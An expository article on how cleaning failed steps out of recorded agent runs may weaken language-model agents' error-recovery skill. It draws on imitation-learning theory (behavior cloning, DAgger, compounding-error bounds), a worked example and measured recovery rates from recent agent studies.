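# Loss of error-recovery skill when agent trajectories are cleaned of mistakes

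## How agents are trained on recorded runs, and what cleaning removes

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. Developers often improve such agents by training them further on recordings of earlier runs, and many first remove the parts where something went wrong. This may weaken the agent's error-recovery skill, because an agent trained only on runs without mistakes may not know what to do after making one. Whether that happens, and how serious the loss is, depends on details of the training data that the word "cleaning" tends to leave unspecified.

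### The agent loop and its record

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called a harness, finds the command or tool call in that text, runs it, and adds the output to what the model reads next. One common harness, Terminus 2, gives the agent only a command-line session inside an isolated container. At each turn, the model receives the current terminal output and replies with a short structured record containing an analysis, a plan and the commands to send, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes.

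The full record of a run is its trajectory: the task, then actions and observations in alternation. An action and the observation that comes back make up one step, and everything before a given step is that step's history. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, write the agent's choice as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, h_t)$$

which means that the model π draws its action at time t from a probability distribution that depends on the task instruction I and the history h_t. Runs vary a great deal in length. The trajectories that Zou and colleagues collected average 52.8 turns, while tasks from nine other open collections took between 4 and 16 turns on average under the same settings.

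Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already had its general training and adjusts it to reproduce given outputs. For an agent the outputs are the recorded actions, usually those of a stronger model. The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. Each step supplies one training pair, with the history as input and the next action as target, and training lowers the loss

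$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, h_t)$$

which grows with the improbability of the recorded actions under the student's current parameters θ. Researchers in imitation learning call this behavior cloning. Nothing in the sum marks an action as good or bad. If the recording contains it, the student learns to produce it.

The training loss excludes observations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, treats this rule as non-negotiable because a model that learns to predict tool output will start inventing it instead of calling the tool. Some pipelines feed in a whole trajectory and compute the loss at every action, while others first split the trajectory into separate examples. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project on data-analysis agents, uses both methods. When splitting a trajectory, it takes the first t turns as context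 and the action at turn t+1 as the target, then moves along the run to build the next example.

### One mistake, four training pairs

Suppose a customer-service agent has to find out when Alice's order will arrive. It looks her up by name and gets her user number, 123. It then requests her orders using her name instead of the number, and the tool returns an error message that the user ID must be a number. The agent reads the message, repeats the call with 123, sees a delivery date of 9 May, and reports it. The run gives four training pairs.

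| Pair | History the student sees | Action it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | `find_user("Alice")` |
| 2 | The task; the lookup and its result, 123 | `get_orders("Alice")`, the mistake |
| 3 | All of that; the wrong call and the error message | `get_orders(123)`, the correction |
| 4 | All of that; the corrected call and its result, 9 May | Report 9 May and finish |

Deleting the failed step removes pair 2, which is an improvement because that pair taught the student to pass a name as a number. Pair 3 keeps the same target, but its history now stops at the lookup, so it teaches the student to get the call right the first time rather than to respond to an error. Pair 4 also loses the error from its history. The three remaining pairs are all correct, but none contains an error message.

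Cleaning keeps the corrective call but removes its connection to the situation that made it necessary. How much this matters depends on the mistake. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) contains a similar log, into which the researchers inserted a wrong call. The agent looks up a product with a user's number, learns that the tool found nothing, and should then look up the user's order. That would have been the right call even without the mistake, so a student model that had seen only clean runs could get through by ignoring the error. Other mistakes have effects that the agent must undo. An agent that has overwritten the wrong file must restore that file before it carries on, and a clean run contains no restoring step.

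Side effects also make mistakes awkward to delete. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, treats as central the fact that terminal commands change files, packages and running processes. If a command that left a half-written file is deleted from the record, the file will still appear in a later directory listing, with no visible cause. The agent's written reasoning creates a similar but smaller problem. In the Alice run, the agent may well have written before the corrected call that the tool takes a number, not a name, which makes little sense once the error has been removed.

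### Four practices under one name

Deleting failed steps from a successful run is one of several ways developers clean recorded runs, and it can be quite narrow. For example, *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and agentic search, removes repairs of badly formatted output from its terminal runs, along with setup text and messages about infrastructure failures.

Replacement puts the later, corrected call in the place of the failed one. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and keeps the reasoning that preceded the failure if the corrected code closely resembles the failed code. In the Alice run, replacement and deletion would leave the same three actions but different text around them. Replacement can produce a record in which the agent thinks of the right call and makes it, while plain deletion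 leaves remarks about an error that is no longer in the record.

Discarding whole failed runs is a much coarser method, and it affects recovery differently. The Alice run ended in success, so a success filter keeps the wrong call, the error message and the correction. The filter discards runs in which the agent never overcame its mistakes. The remaining data still contain recoveries, though presumably skewed toward mistakes that are easy to repair. *ClawTrack* (2026) uses a stricter filter, which keeps a run only if its outcome is correct and its average process score is at least 0.65. This is meant to exclude lucky successes, but such a rule could also exclude a clumsy recovery.

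The remaining practice is to write error-free demonstrations from the start. A person or program that already knows the solution writes the correct steps, and the student gets the three clean pairs without any deletion. The training data may look the same as it would after deletion, but there is no uncleaned original to go back to if the developer later wants the mistakes included.

Loss masking differs from all four because it leaves a step in the history but does not train the model to produce it. Applied to the Alice run, it removes pair 2 and leaves pairs 3 and 4 unchanged, including the error message. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) uses it for an agent that looks for evidence in long videos by moving through a tree of segments. Its training runs contain deliberate wrong turns, which the student sees as context while learning only the move back out. Projects routinely exclude tool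 output from the loss by the same mechanism, so a project that says it "masks" part of a trajectory may mean only that it follows this standard rule.

### Why developers clean

The most direct reason for cleaning runs is that models copy mistakes. Fine-tuning on the uncleaned Alice run makes both the wrong call and the right one more likely. Xu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a single reward for final success goes to every action in the run, so a faulty piece of code gets as much credit as the code that fixed it. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that analyze remote-sensing data, describes the opposite problem. When a successful but meandering run scores worse than others on the same task, the steps that corrected errors are penalized too, and the agent can learn to give up after an error.

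Failed attempts also fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Error traces from programs are long, and most of their lines are useless. Length is a constraint in training as well as in use. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, about 35 percent of the raw trajectories exceeded a limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments). Jin and colleagues drop any run above roughly the same length. Teams with enough hardware can now train on longer runs; Zou and colleagues used 144 graphics processors to train on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.

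Cost is another reason to clean the data. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) needed 160 GPU-hours each time they fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 trajectories, and they ran more than a hundred controlled experiments across the project. A smaller set that trains an equally good agent would save money. A filtered set may even train a better one. *ML-AutoResearch* reports that training only on runs that beat a baseline implementation produced stronger agents than training on all the runs.

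### Developers do not agree

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, the paper on the Nemotron-Terminal family of models for command-line work, reports that filtering out failed runs lowered performance. It compares versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on synthetic tasks with different filters, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The model scored 5.06 percent when trained only on successful runs, 6.74 percent when trained only on runs that the teacher model had completed, and 12.4 percent when trained with no filter. The paper attributes this partly to failed runs exposing the model being trained to realistic error states and ways to recover from them.

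The experiment cannot establish whether this is true, because the student with the higher score also had more than three times as much training data. The unfiltered set had 264,207 examples, and the success-only set had 83,448. On another part of the collection, dropping incomplete runs removed far less data and lowered the score far less. The set shrank from 226,313 examples to 196,940, and the score fell from 9.66 to 8.09 percent, a difference smaller than the reported margins of error.

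Bin and colleagues nevertheless warn in their survey that filtering for successful traces can remove the interactions an agent needs to learn diagnosis and adaptation. Their table of training methods lists "clean-trace overfit" and "absent failure paths" as the chief dangers of SFT on successful runs. They think there is little material showing failed installations, version conflicts, wrong assumptions about the environment, decisions to roll back, and unsuccessful repairs. They base the warning on other people's work and ran no training comparison of their own. The support is mixed, since one of the three works they cite for the warning, *CLEANER*, reports higher accuracy after removing errors.

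Some developers already design their filters to keep runs in which the agent recovers from mistakes. Zou and colleagues have a language model review each trajectory without telling it whether the run succeeded. The reviewer checks that the record is coherent and free of cheating, that the agent based its decisions on evidence from the environment, and that the work is connected over many turns. It does not reject a run for being unfinished, or for a command error that the agent notices and recovers from. It does reject runs in which a false assumption persists throughout or the agent keeps repeating actions that do not work.

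This review removes few runs. Two runs on each of 1,535 tasks produced 3,070 trajectories, and 2,852 were kept. The teacher's pass rate was 50 percent on a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 1,535 runs failed. Even if all 218 removed runs were failures, more than 40 percent of the training set would be unsuccessful runs. After training on this set, the student, a 27-billion-parameter model, still improved from 41.6 to 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It is unclear whether the failures helped, because Zou and colleagues report no version of the student trained on the successes alone.

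*VeriGraph* uses relatively strict cleaning. Jin and colleagues discard runs in which more than half of the code cells fail, runs with no submitted answer, and runs whose answer scores badly against the reference. They deliberately keep a "small fraction" of runs, without giving its size, in which the agent made a localized mistake, corrected or safely bypassed it, and reached an acceptable answer. When they cut these runs into pairs of history and target action, they drop any pair whose target action produces an error but keep pairs whose history contains one. For the Alice run, this gives the same result as loss masking. Their published ablations remove whole stages of training, so the contribution of the repaired mistakes remains unknown.

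Other recent projects fall on both sides, and several fall in between:

- *RSI-Prime* (2026), which trains models to train other models, selects whole runs by how much they improved the target model but leaves the unsuccessful attempts inside those runs.
- *ReTerm* (2026) goes looking for failure. It saves the state of the environment after a failed attempt, lets a teacher continue from there, and keeps roughly 10,000 of the resulting rescues.
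- *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering by behavior with filtering by outcome. The behavior filter gave the higher overall score, 30.66 against 26.13, although the outcome filter brought improvements in more settings (8 of 12, against 7).
- Raoof and colleagues got their best results from a rule that ignores errors altogether and drops runs with fewer than five turns. Longer runs have more room for mistakes and repairs, but length is all that the rule measures.

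*ZGCM-1* leaves open whether failed runs should be removed. It labels each terminal run as successful or unsuccessful and keeps both kinds, so that a later experiment can train with or without the failures. The runs from one teacher model alone include 8,488 successes and 3,165 failures.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

An agent trained on data that contain no recoveries may still be able to recover, and an agent that cannot recover is not necessarily worse.

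The mildest claim is that cleaned data fail to teach recovery. The Alice run comes close to settling this as far as the data go, because after deletion no pair contains an error for the student to respond to. But the student's general training included a great deal of text about error messages and how to fix their causes, so it may handle the wrong call well without help from fine-tuning.

A stronger claim is that training on cleaned runs destroys a model's existing ability to recover from errors. Establishing that requires measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues took the possibility seriously enough to leave 30 percent of the runs uncleaned for one of their models, to protect its ability to debug.

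The claim that matters most in practice is that cleaning lowers overall task success. Imitation-learning theory gives a reason to expect this, because small errors can compound over a long run. Yet an agent could lose some recovery skill and still finish more tasks if the cleaned data also taught it to make fewer mistakes. Task success can also fall for reasons unrelated to recovery, such as a filter that discards two thirds of the data. Benchmark scores alone, like the 5.06 and 12.4 percent from the Nemotron-Terminal experiment, are therefore evidence only about task success.

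## What imitation learning theory predicts

Researchers who trained vehicles and game characters by imitation encountered the lack of recovery examples decades before anyone fine-tuned a language-model agent. Competent drivers seldom leave the road, so recordings of their driving resembled cleaned agent trajectories even though nobody had deleted any mistakes. The theory that grew out of this work explains how a learner that is nearly always right on such recordings can still do badly when it acts alone.

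### A driver who never leaves the road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network was trained to copy a human driver, choosing a steering direction from a camera image. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains why copying alone is not enough. The driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contain no examples of steering back to it, which the network will need to do when it drifts while driving alone.

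Pomerleau used software to create examples of recovery. For each camera image, it produced 14 altered versions in which the van appeared to be as much as 1.25 meters to one side or pointed as much as 6 degrees off course. The network was trained to match each version with the steering that would bring the van back to the spot the driver had been aiming for. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network, which then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. In a companion paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau writes that the shifted images eliminate the recovery problem, but neither paper compares driving with and without them.

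Pomerleau also considered having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have had to switch learning off while the van left its lane and on again for the return, or the network would have learned to imitate the swerve as well. This is loss masking in all but name. Pomerleau rejected it because covering enough situations would take too long and because swerving in traffic is dangerous. (Robotics researchers later got similar examples by adding noise to the demonstrator's actions.)

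Shifting a picture sideways to make an artificial image leaves a strip at the edge that the camera never captured. The first version of the software filled this strip by smearing nearby pixels, and the network learned to steer by the length of the smear, which does not exist on a real road. A more realistic filling method reduced the steering error on 100 test images by 37 percent.

The right recovery action is much harder to determine for a language-model agent than it was for ALVINN. Simple geometry gives the correct steering for any displaced view of a road, but there is no comparable formula for choosing a command after an agent has overwritten the wrong file.

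### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a learner can lose this way. Their analysis covers a task of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total cost of following policy π. The demonstrator follows π\* and the learner follows π̂. A test on held-out recordings measures the learner's error rate, ε, which is the chance that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations in the demonstrator's own runs.

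A few lines are enough to derive the bound. Until the learner first departs from the demonstrator, both face the same situations, so the chance that the first departure falls on step t is at most the error rate at that step, ε_t. From then on the learner may be somewhere the recordings never went. Its training puts no limit on how badly it behaves there, so the derivation charges the maximum cost of 1 for every step from t to the end, which is T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps gives

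$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If mistakes had no effect on later steps, a learner with an error rate of 1 percent would average half a mistake in 50 steps. The bound allows an extra cost of 25, and actual losses can be a sizable fraction of that. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner trains to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but must use its own previous prediction when tested. For 50 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the example's formula gives about 9.4 mistakes.

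Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can have consequences. This can be shorter than the full task. An agent that mistypes a command and retypes it loses one step, whether the task takes 10 steps or 500.

The quadratic growth also depends on how failures are scored. Many agent benchmarks record only whether a run passed, so a failed run counts as one failure however early it went wrong. The same derivation then limits the extra failures to Tε, which grows linearly with T. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) covers models that learn single steps and must then chain them, and proves that any bound must depend on T if a mistake can lead to a state with no way back. The proof uses a chain of T different steps, one of which the model always gets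 wrong. The model therefore fails every run, even though its average error over single steps is only 1/T, which is small for a long chain.

Cleaning affects the Ross and Bagnell bound in two places. It lowers J(π\*), because the student copies a better demonstrator. It also changes the situations over which ε is averaged. Uncleaned runs include some moments just after a mistake, so the student's errors at those moments count toward ε. Cleaned runs leave those moments out, so a student can have a tiny ε without any training on them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, states more generally that low imitation error does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets.

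### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper already proposed a remedy that trains a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the demonstrator's opening move. That policy then makes the opening move, and the second policy learns from what the demonstrator does next. Each later policy trains in situations that the earlier ones produced, including their mistakes, so it learns how the demonstrator corrects them. The remedy is impractical because a drive of a thousand steps would need a thousand policies.

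DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011 to get the same benefit with one policy:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. In some versions the demonstrator makes a random fraction of the decisions, and the fraction shrinks from round to round.
3. The demonstrator labels every situation reached in step 2 with the action it would have taken there. Nobody carries these actions out.
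4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

If the learner steers too close to the edge of the road, the next round of training includes that view of the road with the correct steering. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting what it learned earlier. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the argument to language-model agents.

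With enough rounds, on the order of uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. The error rate ε_N differs from the earlier ε. It is the lowest average error that any single policy of the kind in training could achieve over the situations that arose in all N rounds, most of which the learner itself brought about. The guarantee is therefore empty if no such policy can handle all those situations. Bagnell describes the result as a choice between two outcomes: either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner, or one of the policies does well over the whole task.

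The quantity u is the most that a single departure can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares hypothetical runs that the learner begins and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the total cost only if the two would choose different actions at that step, and then it adds at most u. T such moves turn a run by the demonstrator alone into a run by the learner alone. Since the two disagree with an average probability of ε per step, the learner's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε.

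In the Alice run, a competent agent needs one extra call to recover from the wrong call, so u is about 1. If an agent deletes the only copy of a data file, even the best demonstrator cannot recover, and u may be as large as the number of remaining steps. DAgger's bound is then no better than the one for behavior cloning. Ross and colleagues expect u to stay small where the demonstrator can get back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been without the mistake.

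This property, called recoverability, depends on the task and the demonstrator, not on the student's skill. Recovery examples should help most when a task is highly recoverable but a student trained on clean runs does not know how to recover. When a mistake cannot be undone, the student gains more from learning to avoid it.

Plain imitation counts every disagreement with the demonstrator equally, regardless of its consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of driving along a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate because it just goes straight, so DAgger may settle on a policy that drives off at once. The paper proposes AggreVaTe, which lets the learner act up to a random moment, tries one action, and has the expert finish the task. It then trains the learner to choose actions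 that leave the expert with a low remaining cost.

That method has a weakness when the teacher is much stronger than the student. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The method rates each road by how well the expert would do from there on, and the expert can drive the short one, so the short road looks better. A student that cannot keep to a narrow road will then learn to take it and fall. Likewise, a recovery that a large model carries out easily may be a poor one to teach a small model.

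### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they used a track that floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the side. The learner was a linear formula that turned a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen into a steering angle five times a second. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

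The policy trained on the person's own laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. Bagnell says it fell three to four times per lap. The policy trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An older method, which gradually mixes several policies, produced one that still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

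Bagnell uses this case to rule out two other explanations. The learner was not too simple, because its linear formula predicted the person's steering well. It also had not merely memorized the examples, because its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. Its errors mattered because each one changed what the learner saw next.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It jumped over obstacles from well away. The learner sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. After enough rounds of DAgger, the learner could get unstuck because the planner had labeled that position. With 5,000 examples per round over 20 rounds, the best version of DAgger covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Learning from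 the planner's own runs leveled off well below that.

The best version of DAgger let the planner make some of the decisions in the early rounds. When the planner made none of these decisions, DAgger reached 2,980, and Ross and colleagues suspect that the early data contained too many examples of Mario stuck in one place. The difference is small, but it suggests that many copies of the same failure add little, even for a method designed to learn from failure.

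In their last experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter, mistakes have less influence because the learner's next input is mostly the image of the letter, with its previous guess only a small part. Accuracy was 82 percent when the learner didn't use the previous letter, 83.6 percent after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5 percent with DAgger. A language-model agent is probably closer to the karts than to the handwriting, because its own earlier actions and their results make up most of its input.

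These experiments do not test cleaning directly. The demonstrators made few or no mistakes, so there was little or nothing to delete, and DAgger added recoveries from the student's mistakes. Leaving errors in a teacher's recordings supplies recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, which may not be the ones the student will make. The theory therefore strongly supports training on the student's own errors, but gives weaker support for keeping the teacher's.

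### Fewer mistakes or faster repairs

A toy model with two states makes it easier to see when cleaning should help. The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. An agent begins on track. At each step it has a chance ε of leaving the track and, once off, a chance r of returning. After t steps the probability of being off track is

$$p_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\Bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^t\Bigr]$$

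and adding up p_t over the whole task gives the expected number of steps off track.

| Steps in the task | ε | r | Expected steps off track | Chance of ending off track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0 | 10.9 | 39% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0 | 5.9 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 37.2 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2% |

An agent that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and cannot recover spends about 10.9 of 50 steps off track. Halving its error rate ε reduces this to 5.9, while keeping the original error rate and giving the agent a 50% chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.5) reduces it to 0.96. Doubling the task to 100 steps more than triples the time off track when r is zero, but only doubles it when r is 0.5. Kääriäinen's sequence example fits the same formula with r = ε, as if the agent could get back on track only by making a second mistake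 that happens to cancel the first.

In a long task, the share of time off track approaches ε/(ε + r), where ε is the student's error rate and r is its recovery rate. This share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Cleaning could help by lowering ε and hurt by lowering r. If it halves ε, it reduces time off track in the long run as long as r falls by less than half. Suppose a student trained on uncleaned runs has ε = 0.02 and r = 0.5, and so spends 1.9 of 50 steps off track. Cleaning that halves ε and leaves r unchanged reduces this to 0.96 steps. If cleaning also lowers r to 0.1, the figure rises to 3.8 despite the lower error rate.

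In a real agent, r varies with the mistake. It might be close to 1 for a misspelled file name, while a wrong assumption about what the user wants may persist for the whole run. The model also treats time off track as the only harm, so it leaves out mistakes that have done their damage before the agent notices them. Still, it shows why an evaluation that reports only how often an agent errs, or only how often it recovers, can lead to the wrong conclusion.

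### Corrections that rest on deleted information

Deleting mistakes may do a second kind of harm, unrelated to compounding errors. The corrected action can depend on something the agent learned only from the error message. Once the message is gone, the agent in the trajectory acts on a fact that appears nowhere in its history, and the student learns to act on facts it hasn't seen.

In the Alice run, the agent learned from the deleted message to use a number. If the order tool's description already gives the argument's type, nothing is missing. Otherwise, the student memorizes the rule from many such examples. This may be useful while the tool stays the same, but it will mislead the student about another tool that takes names.

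Facts that change from run to run are worse. Suppose a server fails to start because its port is busy, the error message names a free port, 8093, and the agent restarts the server there. With the failed attempt deleted, the agent appears to pick 8093 out of nowhere. No student could predict that number. If z stands for the missing information, the student that minimizes the training loss is the one that averages over everything z might have been:

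$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,\pi^*(a \mid h, z)$$

The student learns to name a port that looks plausible. It would do better to try the default, read the error and use the port given there, or to check which ports are free before starting, but training on the cleaned record teaches neither habit.

This account is inferred from the form of the training loss and needs a direct test, but related work on web agents makes it plausible. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies agents whose harness shows them only the latest page and everything they have written so far, so their own notes are their only memory of earlier pages. Ishmam and Marino argue that correcting a wrong click without correcting the reasoning behind it fixes the immediate mistake but not its source. They have the teacher rewrite the reasoning, notes and action together using the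 pages the student actually saw, which at least bases the correction on information the student had.

DAgger alone would not solve the problem, because a demonstrator that knows more than the student can label every situation the student reaches with an action the student has no way to work out. The Mario planner, which could read the game's internal state, was such a demonstrator. In these cases, the student needs an example of how to find the missing information, and failed steps in agent recordings often show this.

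### When length stops mattering

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and more recent theory shows that behavior cloning can do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss in SFT. For a demonstrator that always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the learner's shortfall is at most of the order of

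$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. T does not appear. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step and adds up the errors over the run. The newer one measures how often a run contains any departure. If a single rule governs every step, a longer run gives a wrong rule more chances to err, but it also gives training more evidence against that rule, and the two effects cancel.

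The result holds under three conditions. R must not grow with the length of the task, which is true of a benchmark that gives one point for success. The set of policies must not become more complicated as the task gets longer, so one policy has to serve all steps, as it does in a language model. The set must also contain the demonstrator's policy, so that the learner could in principle match it exactly. Foster, Block and Misra tested their prediction with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. When they scaled rewards to remove the effect of length, the shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer, and on BeamRider it fell slightly.

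Where these conditions hold, a student could manage without recovery examples, because with enough clean demonstrations it would rarely depart from the demonstrated behavior.

The last condition probably does not hold for agents. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies imitation in tasks where the learner cannot observe everything that matters, and finds that the losses of behavior cloning depend strongly on the horizon. DAgger's losses depend on it less, which the paper attributes to recoverability. The paper compares this with the earlier results and suggests that the dependence may come mainly from misspecification, meaning that no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator, and less from having too few examples. Misspecification may also explain the kart result. A linear formula predicted the person's steering well but not perfectly, and no number of extra laps could remove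 the remaining error.

An 8-billion-parameter student copying a far larger teacher is in a similar position. The missing-information effect would make it worse, because a student cannot match actions that depend on messages it never sees. Cleaning might therefore break the condition under which clean demonstrations are enough. This last claim is again an inference, and one way to check it would be to measure how well students predict the action after a deleted error.

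*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) found that the benchmarks then in use were too simple to produce the severe compounding of errors that practitioners see in robotics. A learner can match the demonstrator on those benchmarks, so good results on them are weak evidence of how it will perform on tasks where it cannot.

In some settings, error can grow faster than quadratically. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) constructs a control problem in which the error of a policy that uses only the current state can grow as 2 to the power of the horizon. The T²ε bound rules out such growth when ε is the probability of choosing a different action from the expert's and the loss at each step is at most 1. Exponential growth is possible when ε instead measures how far an action is from the expert's, as is usual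 in physical control, because an unstable system can magnify a tiny deviation at every step. A command-line agent chooses among discrete commands, so the quadratic bound seems the better guide to its worst case.

### A student that can already recover

None of these bounds specifies what a learner does outside its training data, and the worst-case bounds assume it does as badly as possible there. That assumption was reasonable for ALVINN, a network with five hidden units trained only on a short drive. A language model's general training already covers many errors and how to fix them, so its r does not start at zero. Cleaned data should do the least harm when the error message all but contains the fix, as in the Alice run, and more when a mistake produces no message, as when a command runs without an error but writes to the wrong file.

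The outcome then depends on how fine-tuning on clean runs changes the model's existing r. It might leave r unchanged, or lower it through a mechanism that Spencer and colleagues describe. Learners come to rely on whatever best predicts the demonstrator's decisions in the recordings, even if it becomes unreliable once the learner acts for itself. Earlier actions are a well-known example. ALVINN similarly learned to steer by a ditch on the right side of a dirt road, and swerved from side to side when it drove the other way and the ditch was on its left.

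A language-model agent reads its own earlier actions at every step. In cleaned runs those actions were all correct, so continuing the existing plan is nearly always the right prediction. A student that learns this pattern too strongly may continue its plan even after it makes a mistake and the error message is in its context. Whether that happens depends on how strongly fine-tuning overrides what the model learned before. None of the bounds includes a term for this, so the value of r can only come from measurements of real agents.

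## How often agents make and repair mistakes

Several studies from late 2026 measure how often real agents make mistakes and recover from them. The reported recovery rates range from under 1 percent to about two thirds, largely because the studies count different things.

### Counting errors in ordinary runs

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) present a method for training agents to recover from errors. They first measured how well a model recovers without this training. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on two benchmarks. In BFCL-v3, the agent carries out a series of requests by calling tools that change an application's data. In τ²-bench, it serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each run and marked every step that contained a clear error. A step counted as an error only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the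 time, so a reasonable attempt that failed did not count. An error counted as repaired only if a later step addressed it and the record showed that its effects were gone.

| Measure | What it counts | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error trajectory rate | Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Error step rate | Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Step recovery rate | Erroneous steps that the agent later repaired | 19.2% | 17.5% |
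| Complete recovery rate | Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% |

The model repaired individual errors about equally often on the two benchmarks, but its complete recovery rate was five times as high on BFCL-v3. The number of errors per run probably explains most of the difference. If each error had a 17.5 percent chance of repair, independently of the others, an agent that made two errors would repair both 3 percent of the time.

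In the two-state model, r is the probability of repairing an error in a single step, so neither recovery rate is r. An agent with m steps left repairs an error with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m. With ten steps left, a repair rate of 19 percent corresponds to an r of about 0.02.

Duan, Jia and colleagues found much higher rates in *When to Intervene?* (2026). They examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two language models labeled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52 percent, without outside help. The rate was 54.8 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in browsers and desktop applications, and 32.8 percent on a set of web tasks. On OSWorld, the rate was 45.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

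Stronger models explain part of the gap between the two studies, and different counting rules explain some of the rest. If an agent repeats a wrong call five times and never fixes it, Duan and colleagues count one unrepaired error, while Li and Cai count five. Duan and colleagues also count a repair even when the agent shows no sign of noticing a problem, such as when it switches back and forth between two product pages and then picks the right product. There were 172 such cases among the 725.

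Most repairs in this second study were quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78. Almost half of the errors were never repaired. A single recovery rate can't explain both results. If every error had the same chance of repair at each step, a median of two steps would require a chance of about 0.3, and nearly all errors would be repaired within ten steps. Some of the unrepaired errors came too late in a run to leave time for a repair, but the more likely explanation is that there are two kinds of error, one that agents fix almost at once and one that they hardly ever fix. Recovery examples in training should help more with the second kind.

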